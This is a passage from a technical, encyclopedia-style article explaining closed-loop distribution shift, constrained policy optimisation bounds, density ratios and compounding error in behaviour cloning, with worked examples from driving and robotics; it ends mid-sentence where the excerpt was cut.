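# Closed-Loop Distribution Shift: When a Policy Leaves the States Its Data Covers

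## Policies, visited states and safety constraints

Closed-loop distribution shift is the difference between the states in a policy's training data and the states the policy reaches through its own actions. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps a situation to an action, such as a camera image to a steering angle or a robot arm's joint angles to motor torques. Engineers often fit a policy to a record of another agent's behaviour, such as a human driver's or an older controller's, and the record covers only the situations that agent encountered. The new policy acts slightly differently, so it reaches situations outside the record. There it can violate a safety limit that held throughout the record.

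The problem occurs in both reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, a policy is adjusted to collect more of a numerical reward. In imitation learning, the training signal is the difference between the policy's behaviour and an expert's demonstrations (Santana, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

### Open loop and closed loop

An engineer can test a driving network by playing it recorded dashboard video and comparing its steering with the human driver's recorded steering, frame by frame. This is an open-loop test, because the next frame is the one the camera filmed, whatever the network outputs. The loop is closed when the network steers the car, because its steering then affects the next image. If it steers a little too far to the right, the next image shows the car nearer the edge of the road, and the network has to steer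 from there.

Comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, ran open-loop and closed-loop tests on three steering policies (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Drive from a World Model*). It trained one policy on recorded human driving alone. It trained the other two inside simulators built from recorded driving, so their training images included views produced by the policy's own steering. The open-loop test used 1,500 held-out segments of real driving. In the closed-loop test, the policies steered in MetaDrive, a separate driving simulator, where they had to settle into a sensible lane position from a slightly offset start and complete lane changes.

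| How the policy learned to steer | Error on recorded driving (lower is better) | Lane-position tests passed | Lane-change tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Simulator that re-projects recorded images | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Simulator that generates images with a learned model | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The policy with the best score on recorded driving was by a wide margin the worst at steering. MetaDrive's synthetic pictures look unlike dashboard video, which may explain some of that policy's failures, but the other two policies were given the same pictures and passed almost every test. A more serious reservation is that the simulators supplied both new states and a teacher for those states, a model that outputs the steering needed to get back to where the human driver ended up. The result therefore does not isolate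 what the states alone contribute. It does show that the open-loop score did not predict which policy would fail when steering.

### States, actions, rewards and costs

The standard formal description of such a system is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, which for a car might be its position, speed and heading together with those of the traffic around it. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that state $s'$ follows, and "Markov" means that this probability depends on nothing earlier than the current state and action. A reward $R$ scores each step. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that one arriving $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The usual aim is a policy with a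 high expected total:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is short for $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, the reward for step $t$. The expectation is over rollouts, where a rollout is one sequence of states and actions produced by running the policy. A policy often receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image, or a short history of observations. Researchers commonly call these observations "state" too when the difference does not matter.

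Safety could go into the reward as a penalty, but then somebody has to decide how many minutes of journey time a collision is worth. The alternative is a separate signal, the cost, which marks unsafe events: 1 for every step with a wheel off the road, say, and 0 otherwise. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition of the resulting problem, the constrained Markov decision process. With $C$ for the cost and $b$ for its limit, it reads:

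$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[C_0 + \gamma C_1 + \gamma^2 C_2 + \cdots\right] \le b$$

Here $C_t$ is the cost of step $t$, which depends on the same state, action and next state as the reward. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. The definition has barely changed since then. *LOCU* (2026), a method for problems with many constraints, uses essentially the same one.

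### A limit on expected cost is not a ban

$J_C$ is an average over rollouts, so a limit of 0.1 crashes per trip allows a policy that crashes on every tenth trip, provided the other nine are clean. An average limit is reasonable for some hazards, such as motor wear, but clearly not for others. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. One violation ruins the task, however well the robot behaves on other occasions.

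Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Two of the stricter ones matter most for comparison with the expected-cost limit. A chance constraint caps the probability that a rollout ever enters a set of unsafe states:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some step } h\right] \le \xi$$

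An almost-sure constraint requires the cost to stay within its threshold at every step with probability 1. A threshold of zero bans incurring any cost.

The formulations are related because, as Wachi and colleagues note, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. A policy that averages fewer than 0.01 such steps per rollout therefore has less than a 1% chance of entering one at all. Discounting weakens this guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an unsafe step at time 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start, and a car that makes twenty decisions a second reaches step 500 after 25 seconds. A discounted expected-cost limit can therefore allow many unsafe steps late in a rollout. Under a ban, a single unfamiliar state that the policy handles badly is enough to violate the constraint.

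### The states a policy visits

How often a policy is in each state, with later steps discounted, is its state-visitation distribution:

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the values add up to one, so $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the share of discounted time spent in $s$. The expected cost is then an average over visited states, multiplied by a constant:

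$$J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi,\, s' \sim P}\left[C(s, a, s')\right]$$

In this formula, the policy sets the probability of each action in a given state and, through $d^{\pi}$, which states go into the average. Most problems come from estimates that account for the first effect but not the second.

The behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$, is the policy or person whose actions produced the data. The states in a dataset follow this policy's visitation distribution, and *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a new policy may visit states about which a fixed dataset holds no information. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe this setting in detail in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Somebody collects the data once, and the policy trains without interacting with the real system and is deployed only after training ends, so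 it receives no correction along the way.

The support of a dataset is the set of states, or of state-action pairs, that it covers with non-zero probability. With camera images, no state ever recurs exactly, so in practice what matters is how sparse the coverage gets. For *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) recorded 448 short drives in the CARLA simulator under a scheme meant to balance left turns, right turns and straight driving. Even so, 89% of the five-frame windows used to train the network were straight driving, because a 30-second drive through a junction consists mostly of approaching and leaving it. Right turns made up under 5% of the windows, and the error on them was about twice that on straight road.

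To compare two distributions $p$ and $q$, the literature often uses total variation distance:

$$D_{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and it can compare either two policies' action probabilities in one state or the distributions of states they visit. These two distances can differ greatly. Suppose a road has three states: centre, edge and verge. A human driver always goes straight and never leaves the centre, so the support of her data is that one state. A policy fitted to her data goes straight 99% of the time and drifts to the edge 1% of the time. It has no data for the edge; suppose it continues in the same direction there and the car gets stuck on the verge. In the centre, the total variation distance between the driver's actions and the policy's is 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy spends about 49%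 of its discounted time on the verge, and the distance between the two visitation distributions is about 0.50. This example is extreme because nothing brings the car back, and general bounds on how far visited states can move need more care.

A dynamics model is a learned predictor of the next state from the current state and action. People call it a world model when it predicts images or compressed representations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, define a version that also predicts reward and safety cost, so that a planner can compare actions using predicted rollouts, or a policy can train on them. They warn that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because two histories can look the same for predicting reward but differ in a fact that determines whether an action is safe.

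### Shift from outside and shift from the policy

Data can go out of date even when a policy did nothing to cause the change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a crash predictor that is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. They contrast this with auto-induced shift, which an algorithm's own behaviour causes, as when a news recommender drives away some of its readers and so changes the audience it has to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls the first kind of shift exogenous, giving population ageing as an example, and the second endogenous.

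Closed-loop distribution shift includes only the shift that the policy's own actions cause. In the simplest case, the physics and the correct action in each state stay the same. A car at the edge of the lane still needs the same steering angle, but the policy reaches such states more or less often than the data did. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs while the correct output for each input stays the same. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) attributes the gap between a policy's held-out error and its performance in use to covariate shift, which feedback from decisions to inputs makes worse.

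Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, complain that "distributional shift" has meant mismatches between several different things. They reserve the term for a change in some part of the process that generates the data, such as the transitions or the observations. When an ordinary update moves the policy into poorly covered states, they treat the resulting mismatch as a problem of data coverage. Their terms differ from those used here, but they make much the same distinction.

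In operation, the two kinds of shift mix. Snow makes a policy err, and the error takes the car to the edge of the road, where the policy would have failed even without snow. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether the behaviour policy, if it were run again today, would collect data similar to its old data. If it would, the world has not changed, and the unfamiliar states come from the new policy. Reaching new states is not a defect in itself. Krueger and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning normally encourages it, since reaching better states is a large part of its purpose.

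### Low error, low estimated cost, broken limit

A deployed policy can violate its limit even when every metric available before deployment looks good. In the three-state example, the policy agrees with the driver on 99% of her recorded decisions, so its training error is low. Its validation error is also low, because the held-out data comes from the same driver and contains the same single state.

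Real validation sets often share this property. Kieto held out the last 30% of each recording's windows for each steering direction and found an average steering error of about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1. He did not treat this as evidence that the policy could drive. In his runs, the policy drove for hours without a collision when it was alone on the road and had lane waypoints from the simulator's map, though he notes that he observed this without a controlled measurement. A policy with low offline error can therefore drive well, as this one did, or badly, like the comma.ai policy that failed 19 of 24 lane-position tests. Offline error also does not reliably rank policies. *LaWanle* (2026), a paper on why driving models fail at simple turns, reports that open-loop and closed-loop scores rank planners differently on the nuPlan benchmark.

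Estimated cost can also be misleading, even though it measures what the constraint is meant to limit. In the example, averaging the recorded costs gives zero because the driver never touched the verge. A more sophisticated method estimates the cost that would follow if the new policy chose one action in each of the driver's states and the driver then took over again. This estimate is also zero, because the driver would steer back from the edge. The new policy's true expected cost is about 49 out of a possible 100. Achiam and colleagues built their method on an estimate of this second kind, so their guarantee lets the updated policy exceed its cost limit by an amount that grows with the permitted size of the update. A dynamics model fitted to the driver's record has the same problem. The record contains no transition from the edge to the verge, so the model's prediction there is a guess, and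 may well be that the car stays on the road.

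## How a small change of policy can change which states are visited

In the three-state road example, the fitted policy differs from the driver by 1% in the centre of the lane but spends about half its discounted time in states she never visits. That example was designed to go badly, but the general bounds are not much more reassuring. However, they are often far from what happens in practice.

### From different actions to different states

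Small differences in action add up over time. Suppose two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ by a total variation distance of $\alpha$ in every state. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, base one of their proofs on a coupling argument, which also gives a bound on visited states. Run both policies from the same start with shared random draws, arranged so that in any given state they choose the same action with probability $1-\alpha$. The two runs stay in identical states until the first time the actions differ, so they are still together after $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^t$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, that is 37% after 100 steps. Averaging over time with the usual discounting gives

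$$D_{TV}(d^{\pi'}, d^{\pi}) \le \frac{\gamma\alpha}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}$$

which is about 0.50 for $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The road example reaches this ceiling because nothing ever undoes the first drift to the edge.

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound that needs only the average difference between the policies, taken over the states the old policy visits:

$$\|d^{\pi'} - d^{\pi}\|_1 \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)[s]\big]$$

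The left side is the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences over all states. It is twice the total variation distance, so it is at most 2.

The proof is short. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under $\pi$, and let $\Delta = P_{\pi'} - P_{\pi}$. Then

$$d^{\pi'} - d^{\pi} = \gamma\,(I - \gamma P_{\pi'})^{-1}\,\Delta\, d^{\pi}$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the states the old policy visits and replaces the old policy's actions with the new policy's for one step. This shifts some probability to different next states, by at most twice the average total variation distance. The inverse matrix then accounts for following the new policy from there. The shift can persist for the rest of the rollout, and its discounted effects add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its initial size.

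With $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 198, so an average difference of 1% gives a bound of 1.98 out of a possible 2. This allows an almost complete change in the states visited, which can happen at a fork in the road. Suppose the old policy turns left at the start, the new one turns right, the two roads never meet, and the policies agree everywhere else. The starting state accounts for 1% of the old policy's discounted time, so the average difference between the policies is exactly 1%. They share only the starting state, so the L1 distance between their visitation distributions is exactly 1.98.

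If the policies differed by 1% in *every* state, the coupling argument would limit the L1 distance to about 0.995. The bound of 1.98 is higher because policies that differ by 1% on average can disagree completely in one important state. A low average validation error can hide the same kind of disagreement.

### Recovery makes the difference

Both examples are worst cases because the system never returns to its old states. Most systems recover from some errors, and how quickly they recover largely determines how far the visited states shift.

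Suppose a car is always either in the centre of its lane or at the edge. From the centre, one policy drifts to the edge on 1% of steps and another on 2%. If the car returns to the centre with probability 0.5 per step, its long-run share of time at the edge is 2.0% under the first policy and 3.8% under the second. If it returns with probability 0.01, the shares are 50% and 67%. The policies differ by one percentage point in both cases, but the shift in visited states is about nine times as large when the car recovers slowly.

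Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, give a general version for long-run, undiscounted visitation:

$$D_{TV}(d_{\pi'}, d_{\pi}) \le (\kappa^{*} - 1)\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)[s]\big]$$

Here $\kappa^{*}$ is the largest value of Kemeny's constant over all policies. For a given policy, Kemeny's constant is the average number of steps needed to reach a state picked at random according to how often the policy visits each one. The constant is small when the system moves quickly between all its states, and a small change of policy then has little effect, but it can be very large when the system moves slowly.

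This result is of limited help with safety because it assumes that, under any policy, the system can eventually get from every state to every other. A car stuck on the verge or a broken robot arm violates that assumption. The result therefore does not apply to irreversible damage, which many constraints are meant to prevent.

### The cost limit after one update

The usual way to predict the effect of an update is the estimate that gave zero cost in the road example. The new policy chooses one action in each of the old policy's states, and the old policy then takes over. The advantage of that action is the resulting change in expected future reward or cost, compared with following the old policy throughout. Averaging the advantages over the states the new policy visits would give the exact change in performance, but only the old policy's states are available, so the estimate averages over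 those instead. Schulman and colleagues point out that this substitute is still correct to first order. It predicts the right direction of change for a small enough update, but it does not indicate how small the update must be.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, applies the same substitute to cost. Each update maximises predicted reward, subject to two conditions:

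$$J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \le b, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)[s]\big] \le \delta$$

The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit $b$, where $A_C^{\pi}$ is the cost advantage. The second condition, the trust region, limits how far one update can move the policy. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which is another measure of how much two distributions differ. If the KL divergence is $\delta$, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$.

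The paper bounds the amount by which the true cost can still exceed the limit:

$$J_C(\pi') \le b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The term $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the shift in visited states and the other from adding up costs over time. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the worst possible total is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing if, in even one state, the new policy's choice of action adds more than about 0.07 expected unsafe steps.

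Both bounds deteriorate quickly as the discount factor approaches 1:

| Discount factor | Bound on L1 distance between visited states, for a 1% average difference (maximum possible: 2) | Permitted excess cost, δ = 0.01 | Largest possible total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 13 × ε_C | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 1,400 × ε_C | 100 |
| 0.995 | 3.98 | 5,600 × ε_C | 200 |
| 0.999 | 19.98 | 141,000 × ε_C | 1,000 |

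The CPO experiments used $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, which gives a multiplier of about 5,600. Zhang and Ross show that bounds of this kind become trivial as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even after rescaling to reward per step. In *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026), the theoretical trust region has a radius of $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$, measured by the largest total variation distance in any state. This radius is about 0.13% at $\gamma = 0.99$ and approaches zero in the same limit.

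Language-model training has the same difficulty. The state is the text so far, and the horizon is the number of generated tokens. According to *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the classical bounds grow with the square of the horizon and guarantee nothing for long tasks. The paper derives tighter bounds, but even these depend on the largest divergence at any single token.

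Another problem with $\epsilon_C$, which more computation cannot solve, is that it is a maximum over all states, including those the old policy never visits. In the road example, the maximum occurs at the edge, where carrying on to the verge instead of steering back adds about 99 discounted unsafe steps. That number cannot be determined from the driver's record.

### What the trust region buys in practice

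At the sizes people use, a trust region guarantees nothing about which states are visited. A KL limit of 0.01 permits an average total variation distance of up to 7% between the old and new policies. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives a bound of about 14 on the L1 distance between their discounted state distributions, which can never exceed 2 anyway. To guarantee that no more than a tenth of the discounted time moves to other states, the KL limit would have to be about 0.000002, roughly 5,000 times smaller. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty their theory recommends would make the steps very small, so they use a fixed KL limit instead. They apply it to the average over visited states because enforcing it at every state is impractical. The limit therefore does not restrict the new policy in states the old policy never reaches.

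Even so, the practical methods work reasonably well. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid to run in a circle while staying inside a strip much narrower than the circle. In a separate task, the first two had to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO approximately enforced the limit in every task, and in the two point-robot tasks the constrained quantity settled almost exactly at the limit. A method that gradually adjusts a penalty for violations usually met the limit by the end of training but sometimes far exceeded it earlier. With fixed penalties, the results depended heavily on the size of the penalty. For the four-legged robot in the circle task, a penalty weight of 1 led to massive violations, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

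Several safeguards contributed to this. A line search shortens each step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. If the cost is over the limit and no permitted step is predicted to bring it back under, the algorithm ignores the reward for that update and only reduces cost. In all but one task, the experimenters also constrained a "shaped" cost, which is the true cost plus the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The main results report this stricter cost. In a separate comparison on the true cost, CPO came close to meeting the limit without shaping, and shaping removed nearly all of the remaining overshoot.

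CPO probably gets decent results despite its useless guarantee for two reasons. In ordinary control tasks, a small change of policy rarely does as much harm as it does in the fork-in-the-road example. More importantly, CPO runs the updated policy after every step and collects 50,000 to 100,000 new time steps from it. If an update takes the robot somewhere new, the next batch of data contains those states and their costs, and the algorithm can correct the policy. The trust region usually keeps each excursion small enough to correct. Excursions are harmless in a simulator, but a real machine will already have violated the constraint by the time the policy is corrected.

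According to Berducci and Grosu (2022) in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, early methods that guaranteed steady improvement needed enormous amounts of data, and trust-region methods became practical only by relaxing the theoretically sound algorithm.

### Density ratios and missing support

Total variation distance measures how much the visited states move but not whether the data covers the places they move to. The density ratio does:

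$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{d^{\pi_\beta}(s)\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}$$

The ratio $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ compares how often the new policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with how often the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ did. For example, right turns made up under 5% of the windows in Kieto's driving data. On a route where they made up half, the ratio for right turns as a group would be above 10.

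If the data covers everything the new policy does, weighting each recorded cost by $w$ gives the new policy's expected cost exactly, at least with unlimited data. The same weights limit how far any other error can grow. Let the concentration coefficient be the largest density ratio over all state-action pairs:

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a}\, w(s,a)$$

If $C^{\pi} = 50$, an error that averages 0.1% on the data can average at most 5% on the states and actions that occur under the new policy. A theorem about planning in models fitted to recorded data relies on this coefficient.

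When the new policy does something that isn't in the data, the denominator is zero and the coefficient is infinite. In the road example, every step in the driver's record gets a weight of about 0.5. Her costs are all zero, so the weighted estimate is also zero. The weights average 0.5 when they should average 1, because the new policy spends the other half of its time on state-action pairs that are missing from the data.

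Large finite ratios cause problems too. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) notes that estimating a policy's performance from another policy's data becomes harder as the two state distributions diverge. The simplest estimator, importance sampling, weights whole rollouts by the product of the action-probability ratios. Suppose the new policy picks a certain action with probability 0.99 in each state and the behaviour policy picked it with probability 0.5. A rollout of 20 such actions gets a weight of about 860,000, but the behaviour policy produces one only about once in a million attempts. Most datasets will contain none, even though the support is complete. Other estimators use a learned dynamics model, alone or combined with importance weights, so they depend on the model's predictions where data is thin.

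### Two worlds with the same logs

Collecting more data from the same policy does not fix missing support. Suppose a delivery robot has always taken the long route round a building, and no log includes the shortcut through a loading yard. The shortcut is safe in world A but causes harm on 30% of trips in world B, and the two worlds are otherwise identical.

The probability of a set of logs is the product of the probabilities of the starting states, the old policy's actions, and the transitions that followed. Worlds A and B differ only in the transitions after the robot enters the shortcut, and the logs contain none of those transitions, so the logs are equally likely in both worlds. Someone who thought the worlds equally probable before reading the logs should still think so afterwards, however many trips the logs contain.

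No method can therefore certify the shortcut from the logs alone. Any estimator is a function of the logs, perhaps with some added randomness, so its output has the same distribution in both worlds. If it classifies the shortcut as safe 95% of the time in world A, it also does so 95% of the time in world B. If it estimates the probability of harm, the estimate will be wrong by at least 0.15 in one of the two. A neural network will still produce a number for the shortcut, but that number depends on how the network extrapolates, and the logs cannot be used to check whether the extrapolation is right.

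Further assumptions can break the tie. An engineer may know that the yard is closed to vehicles, or be willing to assume that it resembles corridors the robot has used. These may be good assumptions, but somebody has to justify them by other means. Another option is to collect data. Ten harmless trips through the shortcut would have a probability of only 2.8% in world B, so they would favour world A by about 35 to 1. But in world B, ten trips would cause harm three times on average. Staying on the long route is acceptable in both worlds, and its only drawback is the extra time.

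### Why constraints suffer more than average reward

This applies to reward as well as cost, since a robot's logs contain no rewards for the shortcut either. But constraints are usually more fragile than rewards.

The first reason is that the logs contain little evidence about safety violations. Most steps provide some information about reward, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect violations to be very rare in the logs of real systems. The more careful the old policy was, the less evidence its logs contain about what happens when a policy is not careful. Operators also often take constraints for granted and do not specify them. If the true rate of harm is one in a thousand trips, it takes about 3,000 trips without harm before the clean record would be surprising at the usual 5% level, and that record covers only the policy that made those trips.

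Limits are also tight compared with the shifts discussed above. If 1% of a policy's discounted time moves to new states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward per step changes by at most 0.01. If those new states are unsafe, the same shift at $\gamma = 0.99$ adds the equivalent of one full unsafe step to the expected discounted cost. In CPO's bomb-avoidance task for the point robot, the limit was 0.1 per rollout. However, if the designer includes a large enough penalty for crashes in the reward, average reward becomes just as sensitive to such shifts.

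Optimisation then tends to remove any slack between the policy and its cost limit. In the circle tasks, the best permitted path runs along the boundary of the safe strip, because moving further out earns more reward until the limit applies. Policies that perform well usually sit at their limit in this way, so even a small error in estimated cost can take them over it.

Selection makes this worse because it favours policies whose errors make them look better than they are. Suppose an algorithm compares 100 policies, each with a true expected cost of 0.12 against a limit of 0.10, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each policy has only a 2.3% chance of appearing to meet the limit, but there is about a 90% chance that at least one will, and the algorithm will choose from those that do. Wang and colleagues describe the same tendency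 in learned dynamics models, where optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Such errors are likely to be largest where data is scarce, so optimising for reward tends to take the policy outside the data.

A stricter limit or a shaped cost, as in CPO, leaves some margin for these errors. Neither would help with the shortcut, because a failure predictor trained on the robot's logs has data only from the long route.

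## How imitation errors carry a policy away from the demonstrations

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network), which steered a van from camera images. A network like this can learn from a human driver, but a competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so never demonstrates how to return from the edge. When an error makes the van drift, the network has no example of how to correct it. Spencer and colleagues credit Pomerleau with first observing this feedback problem in imitation learning.

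ALVINN is an early case of behaviour cloning, supervised learning of an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes behaviour cloning as still the dominant way to imitate from a fixed record. The damage it does depends on how a policy's small error on the demonstrated states grows over a long task. Theorists' answers range from no growth to exponential growth.

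### One mistake and the steps after it

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classic answer in 2010, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and a cloned policy picks a wrong action with average probability $\varepsilon$ per step, measured in the states the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states like the demonstrated ones and $\varepsilon$ still describes it. After the first mistake the demonstrations may say nothing about what it will do, and in the worst case it incurs a cost of 1 on every remaining step. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the error probability at step $t$, the extra cost compared with the expert is at most

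$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

If the $T$ predictions did not affect each other, the expected number of mistakes would be only $\varepsilon T$. The second factor of $T$ in $\varepsilon T^2$ comes from the steps after the first mistake. It plays the same role as the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted bounds for policy updates. Errors spread evenly over the task give about $\varepsilon T^2/2$, and errors concentrated on the first step give the full $\varepsilon T^2$. Foster and colleagues note that three states are enough to make the bound tight.

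For a worked case, suppose the policy leaves the demonstrated states with probability 0.001 per step, and every step outside them violates a constraint.

| Steps in the task | Expected violations if the policy never returns | Expected violations if it returns after one step | Chance of at least one violation, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 18% |

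Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the expected violations if the policy never returns to the demonstrated states, but only doubles them if it recovers immediately. The quadratic growth cannot continue indefinitely, because a rollout of $T$ steps contains at most $T$ violations. At 1,000 steps, a policy that never returns has 368 expected violations, compared with 500 under the quadratic trend.

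Recovery matters greatly when the limit is on expected cost, but it makes no difference when any violation is banned, because the chance of at least one violation depends only on the first departure. The policy must also be able to recover on its own. A human could easily have steered ALVINN's van back from the edge, but that does not help a network that has never seen it done. The DAgger algorithm supplies those missing examples by having the expert label the states the learner reaches.

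### When the length of the task drops out

The quadratic bound is correct, but it starts from a per-step error rate, which doesn't reflect how the errors are distributed across rollouts. Two policies could both have a 0.1% error rate over 100-step rollouts, with one making a single mistake in 10% of rollouts and the other making a mistake at every step in 0.1% of them. The second policy is far safer, even though the error rates are the same.

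Foster and colleagues bound the share of rollouts that contain any mistake at all. Their method is ordinary behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is already common in practice. From $n$ demonstrations, it picks the policy that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

The loss is large wherever the policy assigns a low probability to a demonstrated action. Its sum over a demonstration measures how improbable the expert's whole sequence of actions is under the policy, so training favours policies that reproduce entire demonstrations.

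Now take an expert that always chooses the same action in the same state. The expert's rollout and the learner's are identical until the first disagreement, so the probability of a disagreement somewhere in the rollout is the same whichever of them is in control. This lets the proof move from the expert's states to the learner's without paying an extra factor of $T$. If the total reward of a rollout lies between 0 and $R$, a rollout with a disagreement loses at most $R$. The result, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

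$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the loss is at most 14% of $R$, however long the task is.

The argument also applies to constraint violations. If violations are banned outright, a rollout counts as 1 if it ever violates the constraint, so $R = 1$ and the bound doesn't depend on the length of the task. If we count unsafe steps instead, $R$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. The guarantee still requires many demonstrations. Reducing that 14% to 0.1% would take about 140,000.

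It also has conditions:

- The set of candidate policies has to contain the expert. If the best candidate still has a per-step error, the general bound again multiplies that error by $T$ on top of $R$. A horizon-free version survives only if some candidate matches the expert closely over whole rollouts, by a stricter measure.
- The policy must share its parameters across time steps, as a single network does. With separate parameters for each step, there is more to learn in a longer task, and a reward at every step brings back quadratic growth.
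- An expert who acts randomly is harder to imitate. The error then shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ rather than $1/n$, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$.

Foster and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. They trained experts by reinforcement learning on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on the Atari game BeamRider, then cloned them for tasks of different lengths. They rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total did not grow with length. As tasks got longer, the gap between clone and expert stayed flat on Walker2d and shrank slightly on BeamRider. The gap grew with length in a third task, closing nested brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert, which needs a more complex network for longer sequences.

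Each clone had the same architecture as its expert but started from fresh random weights, so some setting of its weights would reproduce the expert exactly. This is the right way to test the theorem, but there is no such guarantee when the expert is a human driver.

### Continuous actions and exponential growth

A policy that outputs a steering angle or a motor torque will almost never match the expert's number exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner gets within about $1/n$ of the expert's action on average and still differs from it with probability 1. The first disagreement then comes on the first step, so counting disagreements doesn't show how far the policy will drift from the demonstrations. That depends on whether the small differences die out or grow.

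One would expect them to die out in a stable system. Simchowitz and colleagues assume a very strong form of stability, in which two runs with states $x, x'$ and actions $u, u'$ satisfy

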